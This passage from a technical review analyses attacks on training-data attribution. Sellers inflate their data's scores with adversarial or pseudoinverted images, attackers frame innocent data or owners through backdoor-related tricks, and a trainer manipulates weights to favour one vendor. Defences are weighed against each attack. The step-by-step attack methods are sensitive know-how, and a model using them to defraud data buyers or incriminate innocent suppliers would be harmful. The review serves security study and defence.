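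In experiments on image classification and text generation, Wang and colleagues altered data to raise its share of compensation to between 206% and 456% of what it would otherwise have been. They write in their abstract that this inflates compensation "by at least 200%", but the percentages are the new share divided by the old one, so the smallest increase was 106%. A seller who would have received $1,000 from a $100,000 pool would instead receive between $2,060 and $4,560.

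The attack also transferred from ResNet-9 shadow models to a developer's larger ResNet-18 model. This matters because a seller is unlikely to know exactly which network the developer will train. But it is a fairly easy test, because both networks belong to the same family. In federated learning, the server sends out the shared model every round, so Gao and colleagues' client can exploit the same kind of alignment without training shadow models.

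### The Outlier Attack

The Outlier Attack requires less knowledge. The seller only needs to submit inputs to the first round's model and see its predictions, and doesn't need data resembling the developer's. Wang and colleagues rely on the tendency of many attribution methods to give outliers high scores.

The low-loss penalty explains part of this tendency, because a picture with high loss keeps a long gradient. A longer gradient makes every score for that picture larger in absolute value, but some scores are positive and others negative. In the table above, lowering both features more than halved the picture's score for the first validation dog. For a second validation dog with features (1, −2), the same change raises the score from 0.12 to 0.28.

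The developer pays for examples in the top $k$ and charges nothing for strongly negative scores, so a seller profits from making scores more extreme in both directions. Suppose scores are normally distributed around zero and the top 1% earn money. If a seller increases the spread of their own examples' scores by half, about 6% of those scores pass the cut-off, six times as many as before. Under these assumptions, a 53% wider spread would be enough to produce even the largest effect that Wang and colleagues found. Subtracting money for negative scores would remove much of this advantage, but honest sellers would then sometimes owe the developer money.

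Wang and colleagues create outliers using adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model predict wrongly. A buyer would notice cruder outliers, such as pictures of static. The attack is black-box, meaning the seller sees only the model's outputs and cannot compute gradients. In a simple version, the seller changes a few pixels, queries the model again, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct label has fallen. After enough queries, a picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the model classifies it wrongly or with low confidence. The seller then submits it with the correct label, "dog".

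The obvious worry is that the developer will train the second model on these pictures, and the model may simply learn them. Their loss would fall, and their gradients would shrink. For a strictly convex loss, adding one example to $n$ others moves the weights by roughly

$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w,z),$$

so the picture's gradient under the new model should be close to its gradient under the old one when $n$ is large. Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is of this order, $O(1/n)$.

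A bound of this kind justifies using the old model to predict the new one when the training set is large, but it does not ensure that a picture reaches the top $k$. It also includes an unstated constant, which is largest for the examples the attack creates. In linear regression, for example, when a developer adds an example with leverage $h$ to the training set, the model's error on it shrinks to $1-h$ times its previous value. With 10,000 training examples, the error on a typical picture falls to 99% of its previous value if the model has 100 weights, and to half if it has 5,000. The error falls further for an outlier, which has above-average leverage. Several altered pictures that resemble one another also help the model learn each of them. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about large neural networks, and the case for the attack on them rests on the experiments.

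Those experiments are fairly convincing. The altered data earned between 185% and 643% of its original share. The Outlier Attack needs less information than the Shadow Attack, yet its maximum was considerably higher and its minimum slightly lower. It also shows that when a developer lets the public query a model, sellers can use the model to prepare their next delivery. Keating and colleagues found a related effect from the developer's side, where attribution moved towards data the model had learned less well.

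Sellers may not always need an optimiser. *Investigating Domain-Specific Attacks on Data Attribution* (2026), a student project on models that generate written music, reports that simple edits to chords, motifs and arpeggios could influence training examples' scores. A composer could make such edits by hand, and a buyer would have trouble telling them from ordinary variation. Someone could use the same techniques to implicate benign data, since a developer investigating a fault will blame the examples that score high.

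### Inverting images to raise memorization scores

Do and colleagues attack the memorization score. A seller can raise the score by supplying pictures that the model would get wrong unless it had trained on those exact pictures.

Do and colleagues begin with a theorem about sensitivity, which is how much the answer to a question about a dataset can change when one example changes. They construct a training procedure whose memorization scores never exceed a small limit, and prove that, with some minimum probability, it produces a question whose answer on the training data is far from its answer for the whole population. This error can be larger for more sensitive questions. They conclude that low memorization conflicts with accuracy, and that a seller can therefore always find new examples that an accurate model will memorize.

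The theorem proves only that one procedure with low memorization scores is inaccurate. The conclusion requires every such procedure to be inaccurate, which is false in general. If every photograph in a market shows a dog, a program that always answers "dog" is perfectly accurate, and every example has a memorization score of zero because the program ignores its training data. Realistic tasks are harder, and accurate models probably do have to memorize some unusual examples, but the evidence for that comes from experiments such as Feldman and Zhang's rather than from the theorem.

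The theorem led Do and colleagues to an attack. A small change to a number near zero changes its inverse a lot; for example, if the number goes from 0.01 to 0.02, its inverse falls from 100 to 50. They therefore treat each image as a matrix of pixel values and compute its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse that exists for every matrix. For colour images, they do this separately for red, green and blue. They then scale the result and attach the original label. The seller can do all this without a model, queries or knowledge of anyone else's data.

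A patch of four pixels shows what happens to a picture:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.8\\0.8&0.9\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\propto\begin{pmatrix}0.9&-0.8\\-0.8&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The original patch is nearly uniform, but its inverse is a chequerboard. Inverting a matrix reverses the order of its patterns by strength, so the weakest become the strongest. An ordinary photograph consists mostly of broad areas of similar brightness, so its inverse shows mostly detail that was barely visible before.

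Do and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They trained 100 models for each set of memorization scores, far fewer than Feldman and Zhang's 2,000 to 4,000, so scores for individual images are noisier. The table gives averages for VGG-11, a standard image network. The last three columns show how much higher the altered images scored than unaltered ones.

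| Dataset | Score of honest images | Gain with 10 altered images | Gain with 100 | Gain with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The gain per image shrinks as the seller alters more images, probably because the inverted images resemble one another. A model trained without one of them can still learn something about it from the rest, just as redundant poisons lower each other's leave-one-out effects. A seller paid in proportion to the total score would still earn more by altering more images. On MNIST, the total gain is about 6 for 10 images, 36 for 100 and 200 for 1,000.

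The size of the gain also depends on the dataset. Unaltered MNIST images have memorization scores near zero because digits are easy to classify, so even the smallest gain in the MNIST row is about twentyfold. On CIFAR-10, altering 1,000 images raises their average score only from 0.23 to 0.32. A seller of varied data, which already scores well, therefore has less to gain from altering it.

Because the memorization score takes so much compute, markets would probably use a substitute that takes less, and Do and colleagues tested three. The first measures how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. The second tracks how slowly the model becomes confident about an example during training. The third estimates how easily someone could tell that the example was in the training set. With ten altered images and a ResNet-18, the pseudoinverse attack raised all three scores on each of the three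 datasets, by 0.20 to 0.79.

It also raised the confidence measure for two larger models. For a transformer classifying ImageNet photographs, the measure averaged about 0.87 for altered images and 0.02 for unaltered ones. The text version replaces each word-piece's number in the model's vocabulary with its negative, which counts back from the end of the list. The measure averaged 0.61 for 100 altered news articles and 0.04 for unaltered ones.

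Random noise was much less effective than inverting images. On CIFAR-10, noise had an average curvature score of 0.13 when the seller replaced 10 images, 0.05 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000. Inverted images scored 0.36, 0.21 and 0.13, while honest images scored about 0.09. A seller who replaced 100 or 1,000 images with noise would therefore have done worse on this measure than one who submitted ordinary photographs.

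Measures that approximate the memorization score with less compute are easier to manipulate than the score itself. Do and colleagues also tried replacing images with pictures from another dataset, such as items of clothing labelled as digits. With 100 replacements, this raised VGG-11's confidence measure on MNIST by 0.80 but its memorization score by only 0.02. One likely reason is that the model made too few passes over the data to learn the clothing pictures' arbitrary labels, and an example's memorization score is high only if the model eventually gets it right. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, observe that models tend to learn highly memorized examples late in training, so slow learning can serve as a substitute for the score. But a confidence measure may not distinguish an example the model learned late from one it never learned.

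### Whether a buyer would accept the images

Anyone who opened an inverted photograph would see that something was wrong. Do and colleagues respond that appearance is a poor guide to usefulness, since earlier research found images that look meaningless to people but help models generalise. They also argue that nobody can inspect a large dataset by hand.

The first reply is weak because it shows only that a buyer should not reject every strange image on principle, not that inverted images are useful. Do and colleagues' own accuracy results suggest they are not. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images inverted, ResNet-18's accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 78.8% without the attack, a difference within the normal variation between runs. A buyer who monitors accuracy would therefore not notice the attack, and would pay extra for images that bring no measurable benefit.

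The second reply holds for people, but a program could easily check whether neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, as they do in photographs. Inversion is also reversible, because the pseudoinverse of a pseudoinverse is the original matrix. A buyer who knew about the attack could invert a suspicious image and see whether a recognisable photograph appeared, unless rounding the pixel values had destroyed too much detail. The scaling step as printed also leaves negative pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store, so a seller would have to adjust the image further before delivering it.

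The attack therefore shows that the score is easy to fool, but it is less convincing as a practical way to defraud an attentive buyer. An adaptive seller might blend each photograph with a faint copy of its inverse, accepting a smaller gain so that the image looks more natural. Do and colleagues did not test such a blend.

### Why small perturbations had such different effects

Do and colleagues also used the DeepFool algorithm to make small adversarial changes to images, but these barely affected the scores. With ten altered images and a ResNet-18, the scores changed by between −0.03 and 0.01 across the three substitutes and three datasets. Choosing images already close to the decision boundary helped only slightly. This seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose small changes multiplied the seller's share.

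This is partly because the two studies optimise different things. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters a model's prediction, and stops just past the decision boundary. With two classes, the correct label then has a probability slightly below 0.5. An attacker with a fixed limit on pixel changes can keep going, perhaps until the probability is 0.01, which almost doubles the gradient's length and raises the loss from about 0.7 to 4.6. The Shadow Attack directly optimises an estimate of the attribution score.

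The scores also differ. If DeepFool lowers the probability a model gives a photograph's correct label from 0.99 to 0.5, the photograph's gradient in that model becomes 50 times as long, so a gradient-based score could rise a great deal. The memorization score compares models trained from scratch with and without the photograph. A model trained without it has still been trained on thousands of ordinary photographs that look almost identical, and its decision boundary lies in a slightly different place, so it will probably still label the photograph correctly, and the memorization score stays near zero. An inverted image scores high because the clean data contains no such similar images.

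The top-$k$ payment rule, which can turn small differences in score into large differences in pay, cannot explain the DeepFool result. With 100 altered images, DeepFool left their average rank between the 46th and 61st percentiles, close to the rank of honest images. The pseudoinverse attack moved them above the 97th percentile in seven of the nine cases.

This account is plausible but untested. Neither study applied its small perturbations to the other's score, and Do and colleagues ran DeepFool only against the low-compute substitutes for the memorization score. A market that paid for memorization might be vulnerable to small changes optimised to raise that score, for example by an attacker who trained shadow models with and without each picture.

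### What defences would cost

The Outlier Attack works by raising the loss of new examples under the previous model, so a developer could counter it by rejecting examples with a high loss. But the examples a model gets wrong are often the ones that would improve it most. The developer would turn away a hospital selling scans of a rare disease and still buy another thousand routine scans from a different hospital.

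Filtering by self-influence has the same drawback. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and ranked all 50,000 by a self-influence score that is equivalent to leverage. The top fifth of the ranking contained 94.1% of the wrong labels, but only about 4,700 of its 10,000 images were mislabelled. A buyer who discarded the top fifth would lose about 5,300 good images, or 12% of the clean data. If the buyer also paid for memorization, the filter would tend to remove the highest-priced images.

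Li and colleagues mainly study a different kind of defence, a certificate that a ranking will not change if the training data changes by less than a set distance. They apply it to TRAK, which gives most weight to feature directions in which the training data varies little. When they measured distance between features in the ordinary way, they could not certify any of the pairwise rankings, because a small shift in one of those directions can change a score greatly. When they counted shifts in low-variance directions as longer, they could certify 68.7% of them.

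The scores are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from excluding more changes from the guarantee. A seller would push pictures in the directions where TRAK is most sensitive. Even a slight shift in those directions counts as a long distance, so a barely visible change to a photograph might fall outside the certificate. Li and colleagues did not test the certificate against sellers who deliberately alter their data, and they retrained only the last layer of the network.

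Do and colleagues suggest that developers would need stable training, meaning a procedure whose results hardly depend on any one example. Differential privacy is the standard way to achieve this. Under $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, this limits every memorization score to

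$$\frac{e^\varepsilon-1}{e^\varepsilon+1}.$$

The limit is 0.91 when $\varepsilon=3$, 0.46 when $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.05 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. The ten inverted MNIST images scored about 0.63 on average, so the guarantee would rule out that average only if $\varepsilon$ were below about 1.5.

Do and colleagues do not measure the drawbacks of differentially private training, which usually shortens each example's gradient and adds noise. This tends to reduce accuracy, especially on rare cases. The limit on scores also applies to honest data. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, an honest seller's rarest and most useful photograph could score no more than 0.05, so the scores would no longer help much in deciding which data to pay for.

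Stable training may give no protection to a market that pays by rank. If the developer pays for the top $k$ places, shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the payments unchanged, and the Shadow and Outlier Attacks succeed if they move the seller's examples ahead of everyone else's. The noise that differential privacy adds would make the ranking harder for dishonest sellers to predict, but also harder for honest ones.

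## Making innocent data or contributors take the blame

A seller inflates a score so that the developer will credit the data with good predictions and pay for it. Someone who frames innocent data wants the developer to blame it for a bad prediction, and either delete it or accuse whoever supplied it. Framing takes more precision because the framed example must score high on the particular bad prediction under investigation, while a seller profits from a high score on any validation example. If the developer has no bad prediction to start from and searches by self-influence, the framed example needs high self-influence instead.

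If attribution scores were accurate, an example that scored high for a bad prediction would have helped cause it and so would not be innocent. An attacker who wants to frame innocent data must therefore exploit errors in the scores or mislead the developer about which prediction to investigate.

### Provoking a needless clean-up

Hammoudeh and Lowd's detector, FIT, looks for test inputs on which unusually many training examples score high, then removes those training examples until the prediction changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd show that an attacker could mislead a developer who uses it.

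The attack starts from a backdoor that makes a classifier label automobiles as dogs, with 150 poisons among 10,000 training pictures. The attacker leaves the poisons as they are, but puts the trigger on a test photograph of a dog instead of an automobile. The classifier already labels this photograph correctly, and the trigger only makes it more confident. Because the poisons score high for the label "dog", the photograph can look like the target of an attack. The clean-up then removes training data to change a correct prediction. Genuine dog pictures support that prediction too, so removing the poisons isn't enough, and the clean-up also deletes clean data.

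| Trigger | Clean data removed when the trigger is on an automobile | Clean data removed when it is on a dog | Accuracy before clean-up (dog case) | Accuracy after clean-up (dog case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0% | 45.8% | 98.8% | 84.0% |
| Four pixels | 0% | 51.3% | 98.9% | 78.0% |
| Faint noise | 0.0% | 34.4% | 99.0% | 87.2% |

A version of GAS that normalises each layer separately did less damage in two of the three cases, but still removed at least 28% of the clean data. These figures apply only when FIT wrongly identified the dog photograph as a target, which happened 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger. An attacker could keep trying with other dog photographs.

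The full clean-up would have taken too long, so Hammoudeh and Lowd calculated the scores once and repeatedly doubled the number of removals until it was enough. They suggest that this may understate the damage, because the shortcut removed slightly less clean data than the full procedure in the ordinary attack. But doubling can also remove more data than necessary. They tested only one pair of classes.

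This can work even when the scores are right, because genuine dog pictures do help the classifier recognise dogs. The mistake is to treat a correct prediction as an attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose a cap on removals, beyond which a person must investigate. The developer could base the cap on the largest share of the data an attacker might plausibly control. With a cap of 3%, the clean-up would have stopped after 300 pictures instead of removing several thousand. They also suggest having a person check the suspected target's true label before the clean-up starts, which would have prevented this attack.

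Checking the label would not help if the attacker submitted an input that the model actually misclassified. An attacker who wanted a rival's photographs deleted might look for a misclassified input that resembles them, but Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test this.

### Using up the reviewers' time

A cap leaves more examples for people to review, and they can check only a limited number. Suppose a training set of 50,000 pictures contains 50 poisoned ones that a reviewer would recognise on sight. The attacker also supplies 450 decoys, which are correctly labelled pictures that all score higher than the poisoned ones on the suspicious prediction. If the reviewer can check only 300 pictures and starts at the top of the ranking, all 300 will be decoys, and the reviewer might reasonably conclude that the attribution method is useless.

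The AUPRC, the usual measure of ranking quality, would not reveal the problem. It is about 0.053, roughly 50 times what a random ordering would give, even though the first poison is in 451st place. Deleting the top 500 pictures without looking at them would remove all the poisons. Decoys are therefore most useful against a developer who limits removals, which is the precaution against needless clean-ups. A developer could respond by reviewing 300 pictures chosen at random from the top 1,000, which would turn up 15 poisons on average.

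An attacker could try to make decoys with the Shadow Attack by replacing its stand-in validation examples with the target. This should be easier in one respect, because the attacker knows the target but would have to guess the validation set. However, Wang and colleagues measured whether altered images could outscore ordinary ones, and decoys would have to outscore poisons, which is harder. The Outlier Attack would probably help less against GAS, which ignores gradient length.

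The closest experiment to this is in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), which traces a misclassified input to the training data that caused it by ruling out innocent data in groups. The method describes each training example by a gradient that estimates how unlearning it would change the model's last layer, and uses these gradients to split the data into two clusters. It then fine-tunes the model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on one cluster while keeping them accurate on the rest. If the model's loss for the wrong label on the misclassified input does not rise, the method treats the cluster as innocent and sets it aside. It repeats this until it can rule out nothing more.

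In one CIFAR-10 backdoor attack, that loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it unlearned a poisoned one. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, Poison Forensics found at least 96.8% of the poisons, and at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisons.

Shan and colleagues then let an attacker add "helper data", which are benign examples altered to lie between the poisoned and clean data so that the clusters are harder to separate.

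| Attack | Helper examples | Attack success | Flagged examples that were poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan backdoor, face recognition | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| | 1,000 | 64.3% | 96.3% |
| | 10,000 | 21.0% | 94.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope (clean-label), CIFAR-10 | 0 | 86.1% | 98.4% |
| | 5 | 35.5% | 96.6% |
| | 10 | 13.1% | 94.3% |

The helper data made the attack fail long before it made the tracing inaccurate. Shan and colleagues say in their overview that no countermeasure reduced precision or recall by as much as 4%, but precision in the face-recognition test fell by 5.7 percentage points. Their other countermeasures, such as moving the poisons closer to clean data or splitting them into two clusters, did not hide the attack either.

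These tests are only indirect evidence about framing, because the attacker was trying to protect the poisons, not to incriminate a particular victim. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mount a "false flag" attack, crafting a misclassified input that makes the system implicate an innocent supplier. They expect this to be difficult because it would require access to the training data, but they did not test it. They advise developers to keep reliable records of where data came from and to have a person confirm any accusation.

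### Accusing a data owner

Attribution mistakes can do more harm when they lead to accusations against people. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) covers hospitals, banks and other data owners who train a model together without showing one another their data. The owners use secure multi-party computation, in which several servers jointly calculate a result without any of them seeing the inputs. After a suspicious prediction, UTrace ranks the owners by their responsibility for it. Rose and colleagues focus on avoiding false accusations because these could have legal consequences for innocent owners.

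UTrace first calculates the GAS score of each example an owner supplied, using only the gradients of the model's last layers to save time. It then averages the owner's $k$ highest scores:

$$s_i=\frac1k\sum_{z\in \text{Top}_k(D_i)}\text{GAS}(z,z').$$

Here $D_i$ is owner $i$'s data and $z'$ is the suspicious input with its predicted label. Averaging over all of an owner's data would hide a small attack. If 32 of an owner's 5,000 images are poisons scoring 0.8 and the rest score zero, the full average is about 0.005, but the average of the top 32 is 0.8. Rose and colleagues found that $k=32$ worked well on CIFAR-10.

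The same property means that a few dozen poisoned examples could be enough to incriminate a dataset's owner. Someone might post poisoned examples online for an innocent hospital or company to collect. UTrace could then correctly identify the dataset containing them, and its owner could be blamed for someone else's attack.

Rose and colleagues train models on clean data and record the owners' scores for ordinary mistakes. They then set the threshold for an accusation so that only 0.1% of innocent owners would exceed it. If there are nine innocent owners and their errors are independent, the chance of accusing at least one is about 0.9% per investigation. If 2.5% of innocent owners exceeded the threshold, that chance would be 20%.

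The table compares UTrace with approximate unlearning, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to forget each owner's data in turn and checks whether the bad prediction goes away. It shows the share of malicious owners that each method identified among ten owners of CIFAR-10 data, with thresholds set the same way for both.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four |
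|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (visible trigger, wrong labels) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation (wrong labels on one kind of input) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew (clean-label) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent (clean-label backdoor) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of innocent owners in these tests. Unlearning wrongly flagged up to 2.5% in the BadNets tests, even with its threshold. Because UTrace flags owners conservatively, it misses most of the malicious owners in clean-label attacks when several take part.

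Rose and colleagues also designed an attack that makes innocent owners look responsible under approximate unlearning. Their backdoor assigns each class a different wrong label, such as ship for cats and frog for ships. The model has to recognise a cat before it can give the wrong label. Unlearning an innocent owner's data makes the model worse at recognising cats, which weakens the backdoor and makes that owner look partly responsible. Adding random labels to the poisons makes the model less confident in the wrong label, which obscures the effect of unlearning the real culprit's data.

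With one malicious owner among ten, the attack usually caused unlearning to rank innocent owners above the culprit. The culprit's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) fell to 0.315, close to the 0.293 expected from a random ordering. At the strict threshold, however, unlearning flagged only 0.02% of innocent owners and identified the culprit 0.6% of the time. UTrace ranked the culprit first every time.

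This does not show that UTrace can withstand an adaptive attack, since Rose and colleagues aimed these attacks at unlearning. They leave attacks on UTrace itself to future work and suggest that poisons might change the model's early layers in ways only indirectly related to the target. They also assume that whoever reports a bad prediction is honest, but acknowledge that a malicious user could submit inputs chosen to incriminate a data owner. They propose adding cryptographic commitments, which can prove what the user submitted but not the user's reason for submitting it.

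### Innocent clients who resemble the culprit

Honest contributors can also be blamed without anyone framing them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLForensics, a method for a server that has saved the shared model and the clients' updates from some rounds of training. When the model mislabels an input as, say, "dog", FLForensics adds up how far each client's updates lowered the loss for "dog" on that input. Malicious clients score high, but so do honest clients who hold many dog pictures, because their updates make the model more likely to answer "dog" in general.

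FLForensics separates malicious clients from honest clients with many dogs by calculating a second score on an unrelated input, such as random noise, also labelled "dog". Let $s_i$ be client $i$'s score on the misclassified input and $s'_i$ its score on the unrelated one. The honest clients should score high on both inputs, and the malicious clients only on the misclassified one. FLForensics groups clients with similar pairs of scores and keeps the groups whose average $s_i$ is positive. It flags a group if its ratio of total $s'_i$ to total $s_i$ is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

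Suppose 20 malicious clients each have scores (9, 1) and ten honest clients with many dog images each have scores (8, 8). The ratio of the second score to the first is 0.11 for the malicious clients, 1 for the honest clients, and 100/260, or 0.38, for both groups combined. FLForensics flags only the malicious clients, whose ratio is below the combined ratio. On CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, it flagged no honest clients in any of three attacks. Using the first score alone, it flagged between nine and ten honest clients.

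The rule can implicate honest clients because it always flags someone if any group has a positive average score. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group must be at or below it. When Jia and colleagues used a trigger too small for the backdoor to work, FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged ten honest ones, probably those with the most data for the target label.

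Jia and colleagues conclude that evading FLForensics makes an attack ineffective. But someone who only wants an honest client accused does not need a working backdoor. A separate check that uses the ratios to decide whether a misclassified input came from an attack might help. It was right for 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes, but Jia and colleagues do not report how it handled the failed triggers. They too leave deliberately crafted inputs to future work.

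The same problem arises when one developer holds all the data and some classes are much larger than others. Jia and colleagues took 20,431 CIFAR-10 images in unequal classes, put a trigger on 10% of them, and chose a large class as the target label. Poison Forensics wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean images and a detector based on GAS flagged 19.1%, or about 3,500 images each. FLForensics wrongly flagged 0.8%. All three methods found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images.

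The test does not show that FIT would make as many mistakes, because Jia and colleagues paired GAS with their own way of selecting outliers. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend comparing a training example only with others that have the same label. That should reduce the bias against large classes, though neither study tests whether it does so on this dataset.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated an attack that gets clean data deleted, and Rose and colleagues demonstrated one that makes innocent owners rank above the culprit. In Jia and colleagues' tests, failed triggers led to unplanned false accusations. None of these researchers chose a particular innocent supplier in advance and made the evidence point to that supplier.

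The argument that attackers could frame data more precisely is an inference from attacks that inflate attribution scores. The Shadow Attack suggests that someone could raise an example's score on a chosen prediction, and the pseudoinverse attack suggests that they could fill a self-influence ranking with harmless images. In both attacks, the attacker alters their own data. Framing a rival is harder because the attacker can't edit the rival's examples.

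An attacker could add a near-copy of the rival's dog photograph with the label "fish". The model can't fit both labels, so its confidence in "dog" might fall from 0.99 to 0.5. The gradient for the rival's photograph would then be about 50 times as long. TracIn's self-influence score uses the square of that length, so the photograph's score would be about 2,500 times as high at that point in training. The rival's correctly labelled photograph would look like a labelling error, although the attacker's copy would look equally suspicious. This calculation suggests the approach might work, but an experiment would be needed to confirm it.

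### Retraining without the accused data

A developer can test an accusation by removing the accused data, retraining, and checking whether the bad prediction goes away. This is stronger evidence than a score because it measures the effect of removal instead of estimating it. In the decoy example, removing the 300 highest-ranked pictures would leave all 50 poisons in place. If the decoys had no real effect, the model would still misclassify the target, and the developer would know to keep looking.

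In one CIFAR-10 test, FLForensics missed two of the 20 malicious clients. When Jia and colleagues retrained the model without the clients FLForensics had flagged, the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs rose slightly. Shan and colleagues also used retraining, to check the poisons their method had missed in one physical-object backdoor. Removing those poisons lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of poisons chosen at random, so the missed ones had contributed little.

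Retraining can also mislead a developer who removes too many examples. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's dog example, the prediction eventually changed, but only because the classifier had lost so many genuine dog examples. The developer therefore needs a comparison, such as removing the same number of randomly chosen examples with the same label. Repeating both removals with several random seeds would show whether the difference between their effects is larger than the variation between training runs.

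Redundancy can defeat even a careful comparison. Suppose two owners each supply 100 copies of a poison and 20 are enough for the attack. Removing either owner's data leaves the attack working, so the test appears to clear both. Rose and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised learner. Let $L_c(w)$ and $L_p(w)$ be a model's losses on clean and poisoned data, and let $\alpha$ be the clean share of the training data. Training minimises

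$$\alpha L_c(w)+(1-\alpha)L_p(w).$$

If some weights minimise both losses, the best weights for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 are exactly those that minimise both. Removing one of the two malicious owners changes $\alpha$ but not which weights are best. The attack disappears only when the developer removes both owners and $\alpha$ reaches 1. With a backdoor, some weights can come close to minimising both losses because a large network can learn one rule for inputs with the trigger and another for inputs without it.

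The developer could remove owners in groups, but with ten owners there are 385 possible groups of up to four. A developer with enough trusted data could run fewer tests by adding one owner's data at a time and checking whether the attack appears. In the example, either malicious owner's data would be enough to produce it. This test fails if the malicious owners have divided the poisons so that no one owner supplies enough.

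## Manipulation by whoever trains the model

The attacks described so far add or alter training data. Whoever trains the model can instead alter the model, because influence scores depend on its weights. Yadav and colleagues study a scenario in which several vendors supply data to a company that trains a model, scores each example by its influence on a test set, and pays more for examples that rank higher. The company secretly colludes with one vendor. It adjusts the model's weights so that the vendor's examples rank near the top, then calculates the scores honestly. This would suit a vendor whose data is hard to alter, such as DNA records.

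### Searching for favourable weights

Suppose the trainer wants to promote one training example, $z_f$. Let $\hat w$ be the weights that honest training produces, and $s_w(z)$ the influence score of example $z$ at weights $w$, added up over the test set. The trainer looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\lVert w-\hat w\rVert\le C}\;-s_w(z_f)+\frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{z\in S_w}s_w(z),$$

where $S_w$ contains the training examples that currently score higher than $z_f$. The first part of this attack loss falls when the favoured example's score rises, and the second falls when its rivals' average score falls. The limit $C$ keeps the new weights close to the honest ones, so that the two models should be about equally accurate.

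The second part matters because changing the weights alters every score. If the favoured example scores 5 and its two rivals score 8 and 9, raising all three by 3 doesn't change the ranking. The first part alone would improve, but the full loss would stay at 3.5. When Yadav and colleagues aimed for the top ten on CIFAR-10 and allowed accuracy to fall by at most 3 percentage points, using the first part alone succeeded for 44% of examples, and using both parts succeeded for 60%.

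The trainer minimises the loss by gradient descent, which requires computing how each score changes with the weights. Each score is calculated using the inverse Hessian. The largest model in the experiments had about 206,000 weights, so its Hessian had over 40 billion entries. Established methods can multiply the inverse Hessian by a vector without building the matrix, but differentiating the result took too much memory.

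Yadav and colleagues get around this by differentiating a simpler expression. Up to a constant, the attack loss is $a^\top H^{-1}b$, where $a$ is the total gradient of the test set and $b$ is the rivals' average gradient minus the favoured example's gradient. The trainer calculates $u=H^{-1}a$ and $v=H^{-1}b$ at the current weights, treats $u$ and $v$ as constants, and differentiates

$$a^\top v+u^\top b-u^\top Hv.$$

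At the current weights each term equals $a^\top H^{-1}b$, so the expression has the right value. It also has the right slope, because when $H$ changes by a small amount $dH$, its inverse changes by $-H^{-1}(dH)H^{-1}$. Standard software can differentiate the new expression without building or inverting $H$. For a model with 5,000 weights, this cut memory use from 8 GB to 1.7 GB. The largest model, which previously did not fit on a 12 GB graphics card, needed 7 GB with the new expression.

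The trainer takes 100 steps, recalculating $u$ and $v$ at each step and pulling the weights back if they move further than $C$. Because the search can get stuck, the trainer repeats it from five random starting points and keeps the best result.

### How often the attack worked

Yadav and colleagues used ResNet-50, a network pretrained on other images, to turn each picture into 2,048 features, then trained a linear classifier on those features. For each of three datasets, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to move each one to first place, using a separate manipulated model for each.

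| Dataset | Training images | Honest accuracy | Reached first place, at most 3 points of accuracy lost | Reached first place, any loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% (5.7 points lost) |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% (5.4 points lost) |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% (3.8 points lost) |

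The comparison method was loss reweighting, in which the trainer gives the favoured image much more weight during training. It never put an image in first place. On the two smaller datasets it could put most images in the top 300, but only by lowering the model's accuracy by around 90 points. The low-loss penalty probably explains the failure, since a model that trains heavily on one image fits it almost perfectly.

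A 3-point loss of accuracy means 29% more errors than the honestly trained model makes on CIFAR-10 and 59% more on Caltech-101, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice. The success rates are also uncertain by about 5 to 7 points (one standard error) because they were measured on only 50 images per dataset.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that the attack worked best on the pet photographs because there were fewer images to outrank. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their number of classes, and more classes give the trainer more weights to adjust. Images that originally ranked very high or very low were the easiest to promote because their scores were the most sensitive to the weights.

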